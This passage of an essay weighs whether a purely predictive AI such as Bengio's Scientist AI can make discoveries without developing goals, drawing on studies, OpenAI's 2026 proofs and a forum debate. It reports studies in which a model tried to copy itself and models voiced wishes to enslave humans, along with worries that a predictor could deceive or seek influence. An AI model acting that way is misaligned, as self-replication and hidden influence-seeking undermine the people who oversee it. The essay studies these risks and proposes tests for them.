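LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the safety argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. One assumption is that software can reliably separate facts from claims. Bengio and colleagues list what this software must do but provide no finished procedure. Their case for accuracy holds in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and they leave how far a real Predictor would fall short to later work. Even the ideal reasoner could miss a danger if the data contained too little evidence of it.

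Another difficulty is that the Predictor may have knowledge it can't express. Users would question it in ordinary language, mathematics or code, and the Explainer would answer in the same forms. Bengio and colleagues admit that the network could hold beliefs that appear in no explanation. This matters for novel understanding because a new concept may be useful to the network well before anyone has words for it.

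The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. Such agents would be easy to build. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that someone could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach a goal and then carry out its answers. LawZero says it is now researching how to extend the design to agents.

LawZero does not appear to have trained a full Predictor yet. On 27 July 2026, it announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA and said they would be essential for training and evaluating the main components (LawZero, 2026). In late November, LawZero's research page listed no trained Predictor, but it also omitted the July safety paper, so it may have been out of date.

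### Intelligence from static data

No one has trained a Predictor, so the evidence that prediction can produce intelligence has to come from other models. The computer scientist Boaz Barak used such evidence in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023) and in the discussion that followed, partly to answer Branwen's claim that agents will outcompete tools. Barak accepts that people will build agents and find them useful, but he thinks most of an agent's intelligence will come from a part that is not an agent.

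Barak assumes that a model's intelligence grows with the computation used to build it. Predicting existing text uses a great deal of computation efficiently, because the model can take trillions of training steps without having to act and wait for a reward after each one. By his estimate, 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, went into training it to predict the next word. He calls this part the forklift, because it does the heavy lifting wherever its driver directs it. A small addition then turned it into a chatbot, and a similar addition could make it an agent.

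That percentage is out of date, because developers now use much more computation to train models through trial and reward. It also measures each stage's share of the computation, which may differ from its contribution to the model's ability to discover things. Barak's argument still partly supports Bengio's case, because it suggests that a model can learn a great deal without being trained to act. But the model Barak compares to a forklift learned by predicting what people write, and Bengio thinks such training can teach a model to imitate human goals.

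## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

### Can prediction alone produce deep understanding?

Bengio's proposal depends on a network reaching deep understanding by learning to predict. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions very accurately from geometric patterns, such as their elliptical orbits, but he could not explain the patterns or apply them to other problems. Isaac Newton's laws explained the patterns and also applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a neural network would progress from predictions like Kepler's to laws like Newton's by itself.

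The researchers simulated planets moving under Newton's laws and wrote each solar system as a sequence of positions. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million of these sequences to predict the next position. The model had 109 million parameters, which is small by current standards. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

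Next, Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, F ∝ m₁m₂/r², doubling the distance r cuts the force to a quarter. The network predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance has no effect. The same search found the correct law every time for a comparison model that had access to the true masses, velocities and positions.

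Some of this failure may come from the test. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, so the positions contain almost no information about one of the two masses in the formula. The board game Othello gives cleaner evidence, because the moves played so far determine the board completely. Vafa and colleagues trained several networks to predict the next move, and about 90% of the networks' top predictions were legal. They then gave each network small invented tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board, and measured how consistently it treated different sequences of moves that led to the same board. The transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and one not trained on Othello scored 0.71, though several other designs did improve with training. When they trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces but still got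 the set of legal moves right, so it had learned about as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

So accurate prediction doesn't guarantee understanding. Bengio could reply that his Predictor would estimate the probability of explicit theories and favour short ones, and Newton's law is much shorter than five separate formulas. But the Predictor could favour Newton's law only if the Explainer proposed it. In earlier work that Vafa and colleagues describe, a network recovered the law of gravitation from orbits, but researchers had already supplied most of the concepts by building Newton's laws of motion into it.

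### The proofs of 2026

Other AIs have gone beyond what people already knew. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains the conjecture roughly as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is acceptable.

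More exactly, suppose a puzzle has many variables, each of which can take one of k values, and each of its rules links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture says that for any small ε, if k is large enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some choice of values satisfies at least 1 − ε of the rules from puzzles in which no choice satisfies more than ε of them. With ε = 0.01, this means distinguishing puzzles in which at least 99% of the rules can be satisfied together from puzzles in which at most 1% can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

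In *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes text messages about the proof from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. Proofs in this area usually encode each value as a long string, chosen so that a test can detect a bad encoding by reading only a few positions. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI had invented "a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, unlike either of the standard codes. She still suspected that a proof using a more natural code might exist.

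This looks like novel understanding in the sense of Benson-Tilsen's essay, since the model formed a concept and used it. He set a higher standard in an online discussion about how soon general AI might arrive, where readers asked him about AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests select the best ones. Its results included a way to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. Benson-Tilsen replied that he would expect many gains wherever a system can work through a lot of algebra, and that such gains indicate little about general intelligence. He said a system that originated mathematical concepts would be a fairly strong sign of it.

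A reader later asked whether AI solutions to open problems, including two posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, had changed his mind. He answered that they had changed it very little, though he found them hard to evaluate. He would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began taking many concepts directly from a model's reasoning and using them in further theory. Even then, he thought, some of those concepts might be ones a system could find without much general intelligence. By this standard, the new code's importance depends on whether mathematicians use it for anything else.

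The proofs would count against Benson-Tilsen only if the model that found them had no goals. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal frontier model but doesn't explain how the company trained it. Since 2024, OpenAI has trained its reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, so it probably trained this one the same way. It has also used such models as agents. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), quotes OpenAI's account of its September proof about the equations of fluid motion, which its agents reached about 88 hours after launch.

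But if a model trained to pursue goals makes a discovery, that doesn't show that it needed the goals. To test this, researchers could train two models on the same data with the same amount of computation, training one only to predict and also rewarding the other for solving problems, then give both the same open problems. If the pure predictor, working within a fixed scaffold, came up with new concepts that mathematicians adopted, the strongest reading of Benson-Tilsen's argument would be wrong. If it kept failing where the other model succeeded, that would give his argument some support, but it would also fit Branwen's weaker claim that agency makes learning more efficient.

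### Does the training signal determine agency?

Bengio expects a system to become an agent mainly because of how people train it. If Benson-Tilsen is right, agency could come with novel understanding, regardless of the training signal. Readers debated this under a forum post in which Bengio and colleagues summarised the 2025 proposal.

One commenter liked the proposal's direction but thought it drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. The commenter gave the example of a program trained to classify chess moves by quality, which would become a player as soon as people treated its classifications as moves. The commenter also expected a powerful system to form hypotheses about itself, and thought errors in its model of the world could have the same effect as persistent goals.

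A defender replied by placing training methods on a spectrum. At the dangerous end, a system takes many actions a second for years and is trained on a company's stock price. Any competent system trained this way would almost certainly be a powerful agent, because the training selects for pushing the world into certain states. Reinforcement learning for current language models is several steps down from there, since the tasks are shorter and less closely tied to the outside world. At the other end, the training signal depends only on the system's outputs, and nothing selects for causing outcomes. The defender allowed that an agent could still appear at this end by accident, or if developers trained a model to copy the outputs of a system from the dangerous end.

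Training on mathematical proofs is hard to place on this spectrum. The reward depends only on whether the proof passes a computer check, not on what anyone does with it, but the model may still learn to pursue a solution through many obstacles. It could therefore become very persistent within mathematics without preferring any outcome outside it. If the October model turned out to be like this, its discoveries would support Bengio's position more than one would expect from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

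The critic accepted the spectrum and agreed that the proposed methods make a system less agentic, but doubted that they would still work in a system with superhuman abilities. A model that learns to predict deceptive agents also learns how deception works, and might apply that knowledge to its own behavior.

Another commenter pointed out that training further from the agentic end may produce less agency for a given amount of computation but take more computation to reach a given ability, such as the ability to cure cancer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it produces a tenth as much agency per unit of computation but needs 20 times as much computation. If agency simply adds up, the result is twice as agentic. The commenter didn't know which effect would be larger and suspected that only experiments could show it.

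The critic's most specific objection was that several theories might fit all the data but differ on questions the data don't settle. A superintelligent system could choose among them for reasons of its own, and nobody would be able to tell. In principle, Bengio's design leaves no such choice, because the ideal reasoner averages over the theories. If two equally probable theories give a drug a 90% and a 10% chance of working at an untested dose, the correct answer is 50%. But a real network could settle on one theory and report 90%. Researchers could look for this by training many Predictors on the same data and comparing their answers to such questions. A consistent lean towards answers that would give the system more influence would be a warning sign, though a bias shared by all the networks could also produce a lean.

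The discussion also suggested a test for agency. One reader argued that an oracle is an agent as soon as anyone acts on its advice. The defender answered that an agent selects its outputs to bring about some outcome, so they have to change when people plan to respond differently. An oracle's answer depends only on what is true, so it stays the same however people plan to respond. Researchers could therefore ask a system the same factual question, vary what they tell it about how people will use the answer, and check whether the answer changes. They would have to exclude questions about events that the answer could affect. Another reader was still uneasy about an oracle that writes code for a robot, because its users would run whatever it wrote.

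*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) compared language models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained on human ratings of their answers. It looked for instrumental goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, which help with almost any task. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the training signal, because commercial models also differ in size, data and ability. Both groups had also received some form of reward, so neither represents the output-based end of the spectrum. A better experiment would start from one pretrained model, train copies with different signals until they were equally good at a task, and then compare how hard each copy worked to maintain an outcome when researchers put obstacles in its way.

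### Can people absorb what the AI understands?

Benson-Tilsen's argument that ideas need a mind applies here only if an AI makes discoveries faster than the people using them can learn them, so it matters how fast experts can learn from an AI. Schut and colleagues (2025, *PNAS*) tried to teach grandmasters new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned the game by playing against itself.

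Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that corresponded to concepts, and kept the concepts that were rare in human games and that another program could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters first tried puzzles based on these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and finally tried new puzzles. All four improved. The sample was very small, and some of the gain may have come from practice, but the result suggests that experts can learn at least some of what a superhuman system knows. Because the researchers chose the concepts partly for being teachable, the study can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

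Mathematicians found OpenAI's proofs harder to understand. The day after the release, Aaronson counted 372 results and wrote that humans apparently understood almost none of them yet. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. When she needed two of its key quantities, she asked OpenAI's Astra model, which put them together from claims scattered across the paper. OpenAI says an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If one team of experts needed a month to understand each result, a hypothetical figure, it would need 31 years for the whole release.

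Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and two doctoral students had been working on a closely related problem. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that Minzer heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September. Three days later, the group posted a 95-page proof of a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. Their proof also relied on a newly constructed code. They warned that the mathematics was complete but the writing was not yet as they wanted it, though readers can at least ask them what they were thinking.

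Mathematics is unusual in that people can trust a proof before they understand it. Lean, a programming language for proofs, lets a computer check every step, whoever or whatever wrote the proof, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. OpenAI released a Lean version of the Unique Games proof. Another recent result established the existence of an object that an influential 1996 paper had ruled out. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that formalization was making the community confident in that statement. The work of understanding the proof, and how it relates to the formal version, had only just begun.

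Proofs are less trustworthy when a proof checker such as Lean hasn't verified them. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, marks which results have Lean versions and repeats OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues." According to Huxiu, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and patched 14 others the day after the release because of a sign error.

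Nothing like Lean exists for most of the research people want from AI, such as the search for new drugs. Even in mathematics, a checked theorem gives people the result without the ability to extend it, so in Benson-Tilsen's terms they have not integrated the idea. If mathematicians learn over the coming years to use the new code in their own proofs, that will show that people can absorb even ideas that seemed alien at first. If they instead fall further behind each year and increasingly use AI to explain what AI produces, the situation will be closer to the one Benson-Tilsen describes.

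### Do values shift as concepts grow?

Even if people kept up with an AI's discoveries, making those discoveries could still change what the AI pursues. The grandmasters are a mild counterexample, since they learned new concepts and presumably still wanted to win at chess. But new concepts are least likely to change a goal as sharply defined as checkmate, and a handful of chess ideas is far less novelty than Benson-Tilsen has in mind.

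A useful experiment on AI would separate learning something from learning to want something. Betley and colleagues came close to this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), though for a different purpose. They trained language models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant inserted security flaws into code without telling the user. One of the models then often gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements that AIs should enslave humans. When the researchers kept the same flawed code but had users ask for insecure code for a class, these harmful answers largely disappeared.

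The models had practised the same skill in both cases, so the skill alone didn't change their values in the ordinary sense. Their values changed when the examples showed an assistant acting against its user. This favours Bengio's view that the goals implied by the training data are the main danger. It is weak evidence against Benson-Tilsen, though, because the models already knew what a security flaw was and did not have to form new concepts.

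In a direct test, researchers would give one copy of a model accurate material about an unfamiliar subject, and another copy the same amount of material about subjects it already knew. They would record both copies' choices before and after. For a model that values "hotness," the choices would include clear cases, such as the fire under the pot, and ambiguous ones, such as the two amounts of water. If the first copy's choices changed only in the ambiguous cases, the argument from ontology would be right, but the model would still follow its old values wherever they had a clear meaning. If its choices also changed in the clear cases, and the second copy's did not, Benson-Tilsen's more alarming claim would have support.

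The material could spoil the experiment, because almost everything people write about a new subject contains hints about what they want from it, and the model could absorb those hints along with the concepts. Researchers could avoid this by simulating a world with unfamiliar laws, as Vafa and colleagues simulated solar systems. The model would then have to form new concepts from data that contained no human goals.
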